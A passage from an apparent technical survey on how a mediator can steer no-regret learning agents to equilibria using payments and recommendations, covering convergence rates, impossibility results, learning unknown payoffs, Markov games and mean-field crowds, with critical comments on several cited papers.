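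This gives $\Delta\le2\varepsilon^{1/2}$ and an average payment of at most $8|Z|^{1/2}\varepsilon^{1/4}$. With regret of $\sqrt T$, the cap grows as $T^{1/8}$ and the average payment falls as $T^{-1/8}$.

The paper gives two rates for the directness gap. The introduction and its summary table give $T^{-1/8}$, the same rate as for the payments, while the theorem gives $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, which is of order $T^{-1/4}$. The inequality above supports the faster rate. The slower rate is also true, but it comes from using a single bound for both the gap and the payments, and the bound on the payments shrinks more slowly. Yorulmaz and Başar use $T^{-1/4}$ when they compare their result with this one.

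The guarantee on payments is weaker than the guarantee on departures. In a game with only ten leaves, the guaranteed bound on the average payment does not fall to 0.1 until about $1.7\times10^{19}$ rounds, when the cap is 1,600. By then, the bound on departures is far below one in 10,000.

### Randomised targets need advice

All these schemes aim at a pure equilibrium. If the target is mixed, payments alone may not be enough, even in a one-step game where the mediator sees everything. Zhang and colleagues prove this with two agents who each choose A or B, earning 1 each if they match and −1 each if they don't. The mediator wants the equilibrium with the lowest total reward, which is the one where both agents toss a fair coin and earn 0 on average. (The aim is less perverse than it looks. If a third party loses 10 whenever the agents match, this equilibrium is the best one for the three of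 them together.)

The agents in the proof play an equilibrium of the game with payments in every round, and a pure one if there is any. They have no regret, and the mediator is in trouble in every case:

- If they play (A, A) or (B, B), their total reward is 2.
- If they play (A, B) or (B, A), their total reward is −2. But this can be an equilibrium only if the mediator pays each of them at least 2.
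- If they mix, the payments have left no pure equilibrium. Working through the four outcomes shows that one agent must then receive more than 2 in both outcomes where they differ.

In each case, the total reward plus twice the total payment is above 1. If play were at the target and the payments vanished, the average of this sum would be 0.

This result is consistent with the theorem that payments alone can bring natural policy gradient agents to any fully mixed profile by a deadline. In that theorem, the mediator can predict how indifferent agents will behave because it knows their learning rule, whereas the no-regret condition allows any behavior from agents who are indifferent.

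The mediator can solve this problem by drawing a recommendation for each agent before each round and showing it only to that agent. Following the recommendation is a pure strategy in the enlarged game, even if the recommendation is random. In the example, the mediator tosses a separate fair coin for each agent. An agent told to play A knows that its partner, if it follows its own recommendation, plays A or B with equal probability, so the agent gains nothing by disobeying. The bonus then makes obeying strictly better, and compensation covers the cases where the partner disobeys. The earlier theorems therefore apply, with "follow the recommendation" as the target.

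The mediator draws the recommendations together, so it can also correlate them. A correlated equilibrium is a distribution over joint actions in which no agent gains by disobeying its recommendation, given what it can infer from that recommendation. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and so is tossing a single coin to choose between (H, H) and (G, G) in the stag hunt. By giving advice, the mediator can steer agents to any correlated equilibrium.

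In game trees the range of targets is wider still, because the mediator may know things that the agents don't, such as another player's cards, and can base its advice on them. The distributions it can sustain this way are called Bayes-correlated equilibria. This setting includes information design, in which one party influences others by choosing what to reveal. Economists usually assume that the recipients obey if obedience is an equilibrium, whereas here the payments lead them to obey.

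Advice makes the tree larger because every recommendation is an extra move. To limit the growth, the mediator stops advising once two agents have disobeyed, which keeps the number of leaves to at most the cube of the original number. Advice also requires a stronger assumption about the agents, because their regret now includes what they could have earned by following it.

### Choosing the target during the run

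The mediator may have a goal but no particular equilibrium in mind. It could compute the best equilibrium first and then steer towards it. Computing it takes time polynomial in the size of the game tree, but is still far slower than one step of a learning algorithm. Zhang and colleagues also give a version in which the mediator searches for the best equilibrium while it steers.

Let $\mu$ be the mediator's rule for giving advice, $J^0$ the value of its goal and $d$ the profile in which everyone obeys. The best equilibrium solves

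$$\max_{\mu}\min_{\pi}\ J^0(\mu,d)-\lambda\sum_n\big[J^n(\mu,\pi^n,d^{-n})-J^n(\mu,d)\big]$$

once the weight $\lambda$ is above some constant $\lambda^*$ that depends on the game. The sum is what the agents could gain by disobeying, so the formula penalises advice that they would rather not follow. The mediator runs a no-regret algorithm of its own over $\mu$, and in each round uses the strategies that the agents have just played as the test of its advice.

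This search slows convergence. The bound on the average payment, the directness gap and the shortfall in the mediator's goal is

$$7\lambda^*|Z|^{4/3}\varepsilon^{1/3},$$

where $\varepsilon$ now also includes the mediator's own regret. If everyone's regret grows as $\sqrt T$, the rate is $T^{-1/6}$. The mediator doesn't know $\lambda^*$ in advance, so it cannot calculate the bound for its own game. On the other hand, it does not need to know everything the agents are able to do. If some strategies are unavailable to them, the same method finds the best advice for the strategies they do have.

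| Setting, with regret of order $\sqrt T$ | Payment cap | Bound on average payment | Rounds needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given target, one-step game or full strategies seen | constant | $T^{-1/4}$ | 16 times as many |
| Target found during the run, full strategies seen | constant | $T^{-1/6}$ | 64 times as many |
| Given target, only play seen | grows as $T^{1/8}$ | $T^{-1/8}$ | 256 times as many |

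In one-step games, the search also works from observed play, at the same rate. Zhang and colleagues left open whether the search works from observed play in trees, and Yorulmaz and Başar have since solved that case under a stronger assumption about the agents. All the schemes above also require the mediator to know the agents' rewards, but *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* does not.

### Experiments with a fixed cap

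Zhang and colleagues tested the scheme for observed play on four games: three-player Kuhn poker (a simplified form of poker), a smuggling game with bribes, a small version of Battleship, and a game in which two drivers compete for passengers. The agents learned by CFR+, a standard no-regret algorithm for game trees. The mediator computed the best equilibrium beforehand and made no payments for the first ten rounds.

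The experiments kept the cap fixed and adjusted the bonus to the observed distance from the target, instead of using the theorem's values for both, which the paper calls very extreme. In most tests, a cap of 8 or less was enough to bring the agents to the exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds. Among payment multipliers of 1, 2, 4 and 8, higher ones brought the agents there faster but made the payments larger.

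The theorem would guarantee anything close to this only over astronomically long runs, but it has to hold even for agents who conspire against the mediator, and CFR+ learners don't. The experiments are therefore little evidence of how tight the bounds are. Other learners were tried only in a smaller test, on a two-player stag hunt in tree form. The agents used multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.1 in one version, and in another they used EXP3, an algorithm for agents who see only their own earnings, with 5% exploration. With multiplicative weights, vanishing payments led agents to hunt together from starting points that otherwise led to the worse equilibrium.

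### Markov games as trees

A Markov game with finitely many states, actions and steps can also be written as a tree, so every theorem in this section applies to it. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) describes the construction for a more general class of games. Agents who moved simultaneously in the Markov game move one after another in the tree, without seeing the moves made earlier in the same step. A chance move then selects the next state. Each node records the whole history, so a state that play can reach in many ways appears many times.

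The trouble is the number of leaves. With $N$ agents, $A$ actions each and $S$ possible next states after each step, there can be

$$|Z|=A^{NH}S^{H-1}$$

of them. Two agents with two actions, two states and five steps give 16,384 leaves, and ten steps give more than 500 million. *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria and Lower Bounds* (2023) has a similar count for a tree built from $H$ repetitions of a game with $m$ actions, which can have up to $2^{H+1}m^{3H+3}$ nodes.

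The guarantees are polynomial in $|Z|$ and therefore exponential in the horizon. For the five-step game, the bound for a mediator who sees full strategies falls below 1 only after about $4\times10^{20}$ rounds, and each further step multiplies the required number of rounds by 4,096. Steering may cost far less than these bounds suggest, since the tree treats every history as a separate situation even when the agents' policies depend only on the state.

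The impossibility result does not carry over as directly to ordinary Markov games, because agents there see the current state, while those in the counterexample don't know whether they are moving alone or in a group. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a constant cap is enough in ordinary Markov games when the mediator sees only play.

Achieving no regret is also harder in a Markov game. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee low regret to every agent in a general-sum Markov game, even if all agents use it and the game is known. This result rests on the standard assumption that the problem class PPAD has no efficient algorithms. If the game is unknown, they show without that assumption that guaranteeing low regret takes a number of rounds that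 grows exponentially with the number of agents.

*Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) gives an algorithm for agents who learn independently, with a long-run error of order $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$. This is $T^{-3/4}$ for a one-step game ($H=1$) but only about $T^{-0.1}$ for a ten-step game. If steered agents had average regret of this size, the steering bounds would shrink in proportion to its square root, so halving the bounds in a ten-step game would take about 1.7 million times as many rounds. The algorithm's guarantee also assumes that all agents use it and that the game does not change, whereas steering changes the payments as the agents learn.

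These obstacles may matter less for steering than for learning in general. The proofs for a given target compare each agent's earnings only with what its part of that target would have earned, so regret against other policies is irrelevant. And when the mediator sees full strategies, its compensation gives each agent the same problem in every round, as if the others always played their parts of the target. Foster and colleagues' hardness result is about agents that must cope with each other's changing policies, so it does not show that learning is hard under such payments.

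A scheme designed for Markov games could perhaps use this to obtain bounds in terms of states instead of histories. Yorulmaz and Başar, whose method also works on trees, list the extension to Markov games as an open problem.

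## Agents whose preferences are unknown

The bonus-and-compensation scheme of the previous section uses only the range of the agents' rewards, so a mediator who does not know the rewards can still run it in a one-step game. But the mediator cannot tell which profiles are equilibria, and if the target is not one, the payments are too small to hold the agents there. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* proves that a mediator can learn what it needs about no-regret agents in one-step games from their responses to payments, and in the long run do as well as a mediator who knew the rewards from the start. Yorulmaz and Başar extend this to game trees in which the mediator sees only the path of play. Both results assume that agents have low regret separately for each signal or label the mediator gives them.

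### What choices can reveal

Suppose that agent $n$'s reward rises by an amount $W(a^{-n})$ that depends only on what the others do. Regret compares the agent's actions while holding the others' actions fixed, so the extra amount cancels:

$$\big[r^n(a,a^{-n})+W(a^{-n})\big]-\big[r^n(b,a^{-n})+W(a^{-n})\big]=r^n(a,a^{-n})-r^n(b,a^{-n}).$$

The same behaviour is therefore no-regret in both games, so the mediator cannot tell the games apart. It can only aim for an estimate $\hat r^n$ that is within $\varepsilon$ of $r^n+W$ for some unknown $W$. This is enough to find the equilibria because they depend on the same differences.

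A mediator that wants to maximise the agents' total reward can't learn from their choices which outcome to aim for. If each stag-hunt player earned 10 more whenever its partner gathered, both would prefer (G, G), worth 12 to each, to (H, H), worth 5 to each. But each player's gain from hunting rather than gathering would stay the same, because the bonus depends only on what its partner does. Both papers assume that the mediator knows its goal in advance.

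### Finding the switching point

In the stag hunt with payoffs divided by five, an agent whose partner always gathers earns 0 from hunting and 0.4 from gathering. The mediator knows only that both payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If the mediator adds a reward of $\Delta$ for hunting, the agent does better to hunt when $\Delta>0.4$ and to gather when $\Delta<0.4$, so the reward at which the agent switches equals the difference between the two payoffs.

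Testing one payment at a time is unreliable, because low regret barely constrains what a nearly indifferent agent does. In Yorulmaz and Başar's method, the mediator tests two payments at a time. It keeps a range that must contain the gap, initially from 0 to 1, and sets $\gamma$ to a quarter of the range's width. It then tests the payments $\gamma$ below and $\gamma$ above the midpoint for $K=16c^2/\gamma^2$ rounds each, where $c\sqrt K$ bounds the agent's regret over those rounds. With $c=1$, the first two payments are 0.25 and 0.75, each test lasts 256 rounds, and the agent's regret in each test is at most 16.

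- At 0.75, hunting is better by 0.35. The agent can afford to gather at most 45 times, so it hunts at least 211 times.
- At 0.25, hunting is worse by 0.15, and the agent can afford to hunt at most 106 times.

The mediator sees only how often the agent hunts. If the agent hunts in at least three quarters of the rounds, the gap exceeds the payment by at most $4c/(3\sqrt K)$, which is 0.083 here, since otherwise the agent would have lost more than 16 over 192 rounds of hunting. If it hunts in at most a quarter of the rounds, the gap is at least the payment minus 0.083. A frequency between these two is inconclusive. In the example, the test at 0.75 always shows that the gap is at most 0.833, and the test at 0.25 may show that it is at least 0.167.

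At least one of the two payments differs from the true gap by $\gamma$ or more, and the test of that payment is always conclusive. Each pair of tests shrinks the range to at most five sixths of its width. Narrowing the range to a width of 0.01 takes up to 26 pairs and, by the proof's constants, up to about 17 million rounds, most of them in the last few tests.

The calculation assumes that the agent starts each test afresh. Yorulmaz and Başar ensure this by having the mediator announce a new label for every test, using the contexts described in the section on memory. Suppose instead that the agent ignores the labels and chooses whichever action has earned more in total, and that the mediator tests 0.75 first. After 256 rounds, hunting has earned about 90 more. The test at 0.25 then reduces this lead by only 38, so the agent hunts throughout, and the mediator wrongly concludes that the gap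 is at most 0.333 when it is actually 0.4.

### Learning the whole game

A mediator with a single agent can manage without contexts. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, it offers a payment for each of the agent's $m$ actions, starting at 1, and after every round lowers the payments for the actions that the agent has just favoured:

$$p_{t+1}=\Pi\big[p_t-\eta\,x_t\big].$$

Here $x_t$ lists the agent's action probabilities, $\eta$ is a step size, and $\Pi$ maps to the nearest list of payments that lie between 0 and 2 and add up to $m$. In the example, the payments average close to 1.2 for hunting and 0.8 for gathering. Those amounts make the agent indifferent between the two actions, and the difference of 0.4 is the gap.

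The update treats learning as a zero-sum game in which the agent tries to maximize its earnings and the mediator tries to minimize them. When both have low regret, their average play approaches an equilibrium, and the mediator's only equilibrium strategy is to cancel the agent's preferences exactly. Old payments may still influence the agent in any given round, but the mediator relies only on the average. The mediator pays roughly 1 per round throughout to obtain this information.

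With several agents, the mediator must also control the others' actions while it studies one of them. To learn what the row agent earns when the column agent gathers, the mediator tells the column agent to gather and pays it 2 for doing so. The column agent then earns at least 1 more by obeying than by disobeying, so it disobeys in only about $\sqrt T$ rounds. The mediator repeats this for every agent and every combination of the others' actions. If regret is at most $c\sqrt T$ for each signal, the number of rounds needed is a polynomial in $M$ and $c$ divided by $\varepsilon^2$, where $M$ is the number of joint actions. The two-payment method of Yorulmaz and Başar reduces this to the order of $MN^3c^2/\varepsilon^2$ for $N$ agents.

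"Polynomial in the size of the game" is a weaker promise than it sounds, because $M$ is 1,024 for ten agents with two actions each and more than a billion for thirty. But no method can avoid this when it has to learn every payoff. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* proves that the number of rounds is at least of the order of

$$\max\Big\{\frac{NM\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\log M},\ \frac{c^2}{4\varepsilon^2}\Big\}.$$

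The first term comes from the limited information the mediator gets each round. If agents play pure actions, it sees one of $M$ outcomes per round and so learns at most $\log M$ bits, while the payoff tables contain about $NM\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. The second term comes from agents who misjudge their own payoffs by up to $\varepsilon$. Their mistakes reduce their total payoff by at most $\varepsilon T$, and as long as this loss fits within the regret allowance, the mediator cannot distinguish them from agents whose true payoffs match those mistaken beliefs. For $c=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this term is 2,500 rounds. The 17 million rounds in the example depend on $\varepsilon$ in the same way but with a far larger constant.

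Learning more slowly doesn't keep the total payment small, either. In the worst case, it is of the same order as the number of rounds. The proof adds an agent with a switch that, when on, sets everyone else's payoffs to zero. This agent earns 1 for leaving the switch on, so the mediator must pay it at least 1 to turn the switch off in every round where the mediator hopes to learn anything about the others.

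### The most a paying mediator can secure

Once the mediator has learned the payoffs, it can decide what to aim for. Vanishing payments restrict it to equilibria, but a mediator with enough at stake may prefer to keep paying for something else. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* therefore measures success by the mediator's average goal minus its average payments. Its benchmark is the best correlated equilibrium with payments, which consists of a distribution $\mu$ over recommended joint actions and payments that leave no agent anything to gain by disobeying:

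$$F^*=\max_{\mu,P}\ \mathbb E_{a\sim\mu}\Big[g(a)-\sum_{n=1}^{N}P^n(a)\Big].$$

Here $g$ is the goal and $P^n(a)$ is the payment agent $n$ receives when everyone obeys. A linear program finds the maximum. If these payments are all zero, the definition reduces to ordinary correlated equilibrium.

Suppose the mediator gains 4 in every round in which the row agent hunts alone and nothing otherwise. In the original stag-hunt payoffs, holding the agents at (H, G) costs 3 per round, which leaves 1. Calculating the alternatives from the definition shows that it can do better:

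| Plan | Share of rounds at (H, G) | Average payment | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend (H, H), (H, G) and (G, G) with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 | 2/7 | 0 | 1.14 |
| Column agent always gathers; row agent hunts two thirds of the time for 2 | 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| (H, G) in every round | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The first plan is a correlated equilibrium and costs nothing. In the second, the column agent needs no payment because a partner who hunts two thirds of the time leaves it indifferent. The first plan is best if a round at (H, G) is worth less than 3.5 to the mediator, the second is best if it is worth between 3.5 and 5, and paying for (H, G) in every round is best if it is worth more than 5.

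The paper supports $F^*$ as the benchmark by proving bounds in both directions. Against some no-regret agents, no mediator can average more than $F^*$ plus a term of order $T^{-1/2}$, even if it knows the whole game. The theorem states a slightly stronger rate than its proof supports. These agents satisfy a stricter condition called no swap regret, meaning they would not have gained by replacing one action with another every time they played it. Their average play, together with the payments, is therefore nearly a correlated equilibrium with payments, so its value cannot be much above $F^*$. A mediator may do better against agents that satisfy only a weaker no-regret condition.

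A mediator who does not initially know the payoffs can average at least $F^*$ minus a term of order $T^{-1/4}$ against any agents that have low regret for each signal. It first learns the payoffs to within $\varepsilon$, then solves the linear program for the estimated game and steers the agents to the solution. During steering, it adds $2\varepsilon$ to each payment to cover errors in its estimates, plus a small bonus for obedience. The paper sets the learning stage at about $T^{2/3}$ rounds. That is enough if regret during the stage scales with the stage's length, but the stated assumption allows regret of $c\sqrt T$ at any time, where $T$ is the length of the whole run. Under that assumption, the mediator should spend about $T^{3/4}$ rounds on learning, and the overall rate is still $T^{-1/4}$.

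### When the payments have to continue

*A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* concludes that steering requires payments that do not vanish on average, which seems to contradict the previous section. It studies a two-player investment game. An investor earns $z$ if the other player stays out and $z+y$ if both invest, where $y$ is positive in good times and negative in bad times. Staying out earns 0. Unlike the players, the mediator knows the game and sees whether times are good or bad. The mediator wants both players to invest, and can send public signals as well as pay them.

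Let $z=0.2$, and let $y$ be 0.1 or −0.9 with equal probability. Investing together then earns each player −0.2 on average, and signals can't raise this average if both must invest in every round. A player who always stayed out would earn 0, so no-regret players will keep investing together only if each receives at least 0.2 per round in added rewards on average. Slightly more than 0.2 is also enough if the signals reveal nothing, because investing alone is already profitable.

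There is no contradiction, because joint investment is not an equilibrium in this example, and 0.2 per player is the same holding cost that the mediator pays at (H, G). The paper's theorem establishes only that some game of this kind requires constant payments, and its comparison table lists pure Nash equilibria, and correlated equilibria with advice, as reachable with vanishing payments. A later sentence in the paper extends the result to "all games", which the theorem does not support.

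The paper's payment rule also pays more than it has to. It makes investing worthwhile even in bad times, which takes a payment of more than 0.7 here, although players who can't see the state respond to average payoffs. In both of the paper's experiments, the signals are uninformative and investing is already better on average whatever the other player does, so no-regret players would come to invest without any payment. The experiments instead test whether players learn faster when a round of information design before the game gives them a better starting point. They do, and the theoretical improvement is a constant factor.

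### Learning from observed play

In game trees, the search for the best equilibrium relies on seeing the agents' full strategies. Zhang, Farina and colleagues left open in 2023 whether it could work from observed play instead. Yorulmaz and Başar answer that it can, for agents with low regret in every context. Their mediator learns the agents' payoff differences and then calculates how an agent could gain by disobeying, so it doesn't need to see the agents' strategies.

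The mediator needs to learn the payoff an agent can expect from each action at an information set if everyone otherwise follows a given plan. It measures these payoffs with the same pairs of payments as before, counting only rounds in which play reaches the information set and everyone has kept to the plan elsewhere. Each test compares the agent's earnings with those of strategies it did not use, and the comparison could be distorted if other agents had planned to depart from the plan on those unseen paths. The mediator therefore promises the tested agent a larger payment whenever another agent departs, so that these departures never make an alternative strategy look worse than it would have been under the plan.

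Their algorithm, Learn-Compute-Steer, does three things during one run of $T$ rounds:

- **Learn.** About $T^{3/4}$ rounds, spread over the run, go to payment tests. Each time the mediator completes a table of payoff differences, it starts another with half the permitted error.
- **Compute.** After every round the mediator updates its rule for recommendations, $\mu$, by no-regret learning. It seeks a high value of $g(\mu)-\lambda\,\Delta(\mu)$, where $\Delta(\mu)$ is the most that any agent could gain by disobeying, according to the latest table.
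- **Steer.** In the remaining rounds it sends recommendations and pays as in the earlier scheme for observed play, with a bonus of $T^{-1/8}$ and a cap of $8N\,T^{1/8}$.

With high probability, and up to logarithmic factors, the directness gap and the shortfall in the mediator's goal are of order $T^{-1/4}$, and the average payment is of order $T^{-1/8}$. These rates follow from how the rounds are divided. The tests take up a share $T^{-1/4}$ of the run and leave an error of order $T^{-3/8}$ in the payoffs, which the weight $\lambda=T^{1/8}$ turns into a loss of order $T^{-1/4}$ in the goal. An agent disobeys more often when the advice is slightly against its interest and the bonus is small. Dividing the error by the bonus, which is of order $T^{-1/8}$, gives a frequency of disobedience of order $T^{-1/4}$. The mediator can pay as much as the cap, which is of order $T^{1/8}$, each time an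 agent disobeys, so the payments are of order $T^{1/8}\cdot T^{-1/4}=T^{-1/8}$.

This reasoning holds only once $\lambda$ is large enough. The paper's general bound on the gain from disobeying includes a term $1/\lambda$, which is as large as the bonus and would invalidate the result. The term disappears when $\lambda$ is at least twice a constant $\ell^*$, the rate at which the mediator's goal could improve if the agents tolerated slightly worse advice. By linear programming, $\ell^*$ is finite, but it depends on the unknown game. If $\ell^*$ is 10, $\lambda$ must be at least 20, and $T^{1/8}$ reaches 20 after about 26 billion rounds.

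The tests are also long. For two agents with $c=1$, the smallest permitted payments and a 0.3% chance of error, the formula gives about 19 million rounds for the first test, even if play always reaches the decision in question. With $T^{3/4}$ rounds set aside for learning, the whole run would have to last about five billion rounds to complete that test. The mediator also needs a test for every complete plan of play, and two-player Kuhn poker, with twelve information sets of two actions each, has 4,096 plans.

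Yorulmaz and Başar's answer to the 2023 question covers a narrower class of targets than Zhang, Farina and colleagues allow, so the best value in it may be lower. Zhang, Farina and colleagues let the mediator base its advice on things the agents can't see, such as another player's cards. Yorulmaz and Başar aim for the best extensive-form correlated equilibrium, in which the mediator draws its advice independently of the deal.

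The assumption about contexts matters more. Yorulmaz and Başar require an agent's regret within a context to grow only with the square root of the number of rounds in which the mediator uses that context. The mediator can then interrupt steering for a test and resume as if the test had never happened. Software that runs a separate copy of its algorithm for each context behaves this way. A standard learner that ignores contexts can have low regret over the whole run and still mislead the mediator, as the test at 0.25 showed. Yorulmaz and Başar list relaxing this assumption as future work. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* also assumes low regret for each signal, but its agents carry their experience under a signal from one test to the next, and its proof allows for the resulting delays.

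They tested the algorithm in a stag hunt and in two-player Kuhn poker, with agents that learn by CFR+. In the stag hunt, the agents began to follow the recommendations almost at once, but the recommendations took longer to settle on joint hunting. In poker, all three measures fell over the 50,000 steering rounds shown. The plots omit the learning rounds and therefore the payments for tests. The stag hunt is also an easy case, because the mediator's goal is to maximise the agents' average payoff, which it is assumed to know, and the outcome that does this is already a strict equilibrium.

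### Steering through a leader's own actions

A leader who can't pay the learner has only its own moves to steer with. As mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues prove in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* that some no-regret learner can keep such a leader well below what its best fixed strategy would earn, if the leader does not know the learner's payoffs. The proof uses two games, shown here with one of the permitted values for the small constant:

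| Leader, learner | Leader's payoff | Learner's payoff, first game | Learner's payoff, second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Top, Right | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Bottom, Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom, Right | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first game the learner always prefers Right, so the leader's best commitment is Bottom, which earns 0.1. In the second, the leader can play Top slightly more than half the time, which makes Left the learner's better reply and earns the leader almost 0.5.

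Suppose the learner plays Right in every round, whichever game it is in. A leader that does well in the first game must play Bottom in nearly every round. The leader sees the same behaviour in the second game, so it plays Bottom there too and earns 0.1 instead of 0.5. The learner has almost no regret, because Right is the best reply to Bottom in both games. To keep its regret low against other leaders, the learner switches to a standard algorithm if the leader plays Top too often.

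The leader could steer in both games if it knew the learner's payoffs, so it fails because it has to learn them. Knowing the learner's update rule can make this learning possible. For example, if the learner uses mirror ascent with known step sizes, the leader can play each of its actions in turn and infer the learner's payoffs from the updates, even if the updates are noisy. As with payments, the leader can infer everything except an amount common to all the learner's actions. Without payments, a leader who doesn't know the update rule can't in general learn the scale of the payoffs either, because doubling them all changes none of the learner's best replies. Payments reveal the scale even when the update rule is unknown, because the learner adds them to its payoffs in the same units.

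*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* credits payments with avoiding the impossibility result. That is true in the paper's setting, but the mediator there also knows that regret is at most $c\sqrt T$, and therefore how long a test has to last. A leader with the same knowledge could tell these two games apart by playing Top for the first $T^{3/4}$ rounds, since a learner that stuck to Right in the second game would exceed this regret bound. Without such a bound, payments would not be enough. Suppose a second agent, who earns nothing either way, chooses between Top and Bottom, and the mediator's goal equals the leader's payoff. In the first game, the mediator loses 0.1 in every round spent on Top, so a mediator that does well there can run such tests in only a vanishing share of rounds. A learner in the second game can then behave as if it were in the first, with vanishing average regret,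 and the mediator never finds out which game is being played.

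## Very large populations with unknown dynamics

The learning methods of the previous section test every combination of actions, which is impractical with many agents. Widmer and colleagues avoid this by treating the agents as a crowd in which only proportions matter. Their mediator doesn't know how actions change the state or what the agents earn, and the agents may base their actions on their whole past. The mediator can still bring the crowd's average behaviour close to the best achievable, but it may have to keep paying a fixed amount in every round.

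### Games against a crowd

In a mean-field game, a very large number of identical agents each respond to the population as a whole. Let $\mu_h(s,a)$ be the share of agents who are in state $s$ and take action $a$ at step $h$. Each of these agents earns a reward $r_h(s,a,\mu_h)$, between 0 and $r_{\max}$, and moves to state $s'$ with probability $P_h(s'\mid s,a)$. In a population version of the stag hunt, each agent meets a random partner. If a share $p$ of the population hunts, hunting earns $5p$ on average and gathering earns $2+2p$.

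The rewards depend on the crowd, but the transition probabilities do not. A crowded beach may be less pleasant, but the crowd cannot slow anyone's walk to it. A policy $\pi$ therefore produces the same distribution $\mu^\pi$ whatever everyone else does:

$$\mu^\pi_{h+1}(s,a)=\pi_{h+1}(a\mid s)\sum_{s',a'}P_h(s\mid s',a')\,\mu^\pi_h(s',a').$$

An agent's expected reward is then the sum of the rewards weighted by $\mu^\pi$, written $\langle r,\mu^\pi\rangle$. Some single policy $\bar\pi$ would produce the population's average distribution $\bar\mu$, so the mediator can treat the population as one agent.

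Before each round, the mediator fixes a rule $u_t$ that sets payments according to the population's distribution. After the round, it sees that distribution exactly, along with the path and noisy rewards of one randomly chosen agent.

### Adaptive regret

A mediator that explores has to change its target during the run, and agents with low ordinary regret may not follow the change. Suppose it adds a reward of 1 to action A in the first 5,000 rounds and to action B in the next 5,000. Agents who use multiplicative weights with a standard step size still play A in about 4,970 of the last 5,000 rounds, because A's total reward stays higher than B's until the end. They have almost no regret over the whole run, because they earn about 5,000, which is what either action alone would have earned.

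Widmer and colleagues use an example of this kind to justify a stronger assumption, low adaptive regret. Hazan and Seshadhri (2009), in *Efficient learning algorithms for changing environments*, define this as the largest regret over any unbroken stretch of rounds. For agent $n$ in the crowd it is

$$\max_{1\le a<b\le T}\ \max_{\mu}\ \sum_{t=a}^{b}\big\langle r(\bar\mu_t)+u_t(\bar\mu_t),\ \mu-\mu^{\pi^n_t}\big\rangle ,$$

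where $\mu$ ranges over all distributions that a policy can produce. Write $\mathrm{Ad}(T)$ for a bound on this quantity. In the example it is nearly 5,000, all of it from the second half. Online gradient ascent with a step size of 0.01 switches from A to B in only 200 rounds. A probability cannot rise above 1, so A builds up no lead.

Hazan and Seshadhri also show how to adapt other learners. The agent runs several copies of its algorithm, each started at a different time, and gives more weight to those that have performed better. This multiplies the computation by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. *On the Computational Efficiency of Adaptive and Dynamic Regret Minimization* (Lu and Hazan, 2022) reduces this to a factor that grows with the logarithm of that logarithm.

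If the mediator uses $K$ targets one after another, the agents' regret against the whole sequence is at most $K\,\mathrm{Ad}(T)$, because each target occupies one stretch. Ordinary regret does not give this bound, because good results in an earlier stretch can offset heavy losses in a later one. Ordinary regret is enough for a single fixed target. Yorulmaz and Başar use separate contexts for changing tasks instead.

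The same bound $\mathrm{Ad}(T)$ applies to every stretch of rounds, however short. If the bound is 2,000 and the agents lose 1 per round by ignoring a new target, they can ignore it for 2,000 rounds without exceeding the bound. Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz (2015), in *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, study a stronger condition, in which the bound is smaller for shorter stretches. They prove that no algorithm can meet this condition if agents see only the payoff of the action they took. The steering theorems do not need the stronger condition.

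### Steering to a given policy

Suppose first that the agents have no rewards of their own and the mediator wants them to follow a policy $\pi$. It does not know the transitions, so it cannot calculate the distribution $\mu^\pi$ and aim at that. Widmer and colleagues base the payments on how the crowd's choices in each state differ from the target's. Leaving out the step index, let

$$\delta(s,a)=\bar\mu(s)\big[\pi(a\mid s)-\bar\pi(a\mid s)\big],\qquad v_\pi(s,a)=\delta(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\,\delta(s,a').$$

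Here $\bar\mu(s)$ is the share of agents in state $s$, and $\delta$ is positive for actions that the crowd uses too little. The mediator pays $v_\pi(s,a)$ plus the largest absolute value of $v_\pi$. The second term keeps payments non-negative and is the same in every state, as in the construction for known learning rules.

An agent that follows the target earns an average $v_\pi$ of exactly zero in every state. The mediator therefore does not need to know which states the agent will reach. The crowd as a whole earns less than zero unless it already matches the target in the states it visits, and its shortfall is

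$$\big\langle v_\pi(\bar\mu),\,\mu^\pi-\bar\mu\big\rangle=\sum_{h,s,a}\bar\mu_h(s)^2\big(\pi_h(a\mid s)-\bar\pi_h(a\mid s)\big)^2 .$$

This is the agents' regret against the target, so low regret forces the crowd's average policy towards $\pi$. The distributions also converge, because the distance between them is at most $H$ times the average difference between the policies in the states the crowd visits.

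In a one-step game where everyone should play A, let $x$ be the share of agents who still play B. Under the formula, agents receive $2x$ for playing A and nothing for playing B, so the payment shrinks as more agents play A. Their regret in the round is $2x^2$. If adaptive regret is at most 2,000 over a million rounds, $x$ averages at most 3.2%, and agents receive at most about 63,000 each in total, on average.

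### Optimistic exploration

A mediator that has only a goal $g(\mu)$ must also find out which policy is best. This requires data from states that the agents may not visit on their own, and only the agents can collect that data.

The mediator keeps the set of transition tables that are plausible given the paths it has seen. It picks the table from this set and the policy that together give the highest value of the goal, then steers the crowd to that policy. If the real value is as high as predicted, the crowd is already doing as well as possible. Otherwise the predicted and real distributions differ, so the crowd visits places where the table is wrong, and the new data help correct it.

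The mediator changes its target only when the number of observations for some combination of step, state and action has doubled. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, it therefore uses at most $K=HSA\log_2T$ targets, which is about 400 for two states, two actions, five steps and a million rounds. The regret bound is $K\,\mathrm{Ad}(T)$, so it would be useless if the target changed every round.

### Pessimistic reward estimates

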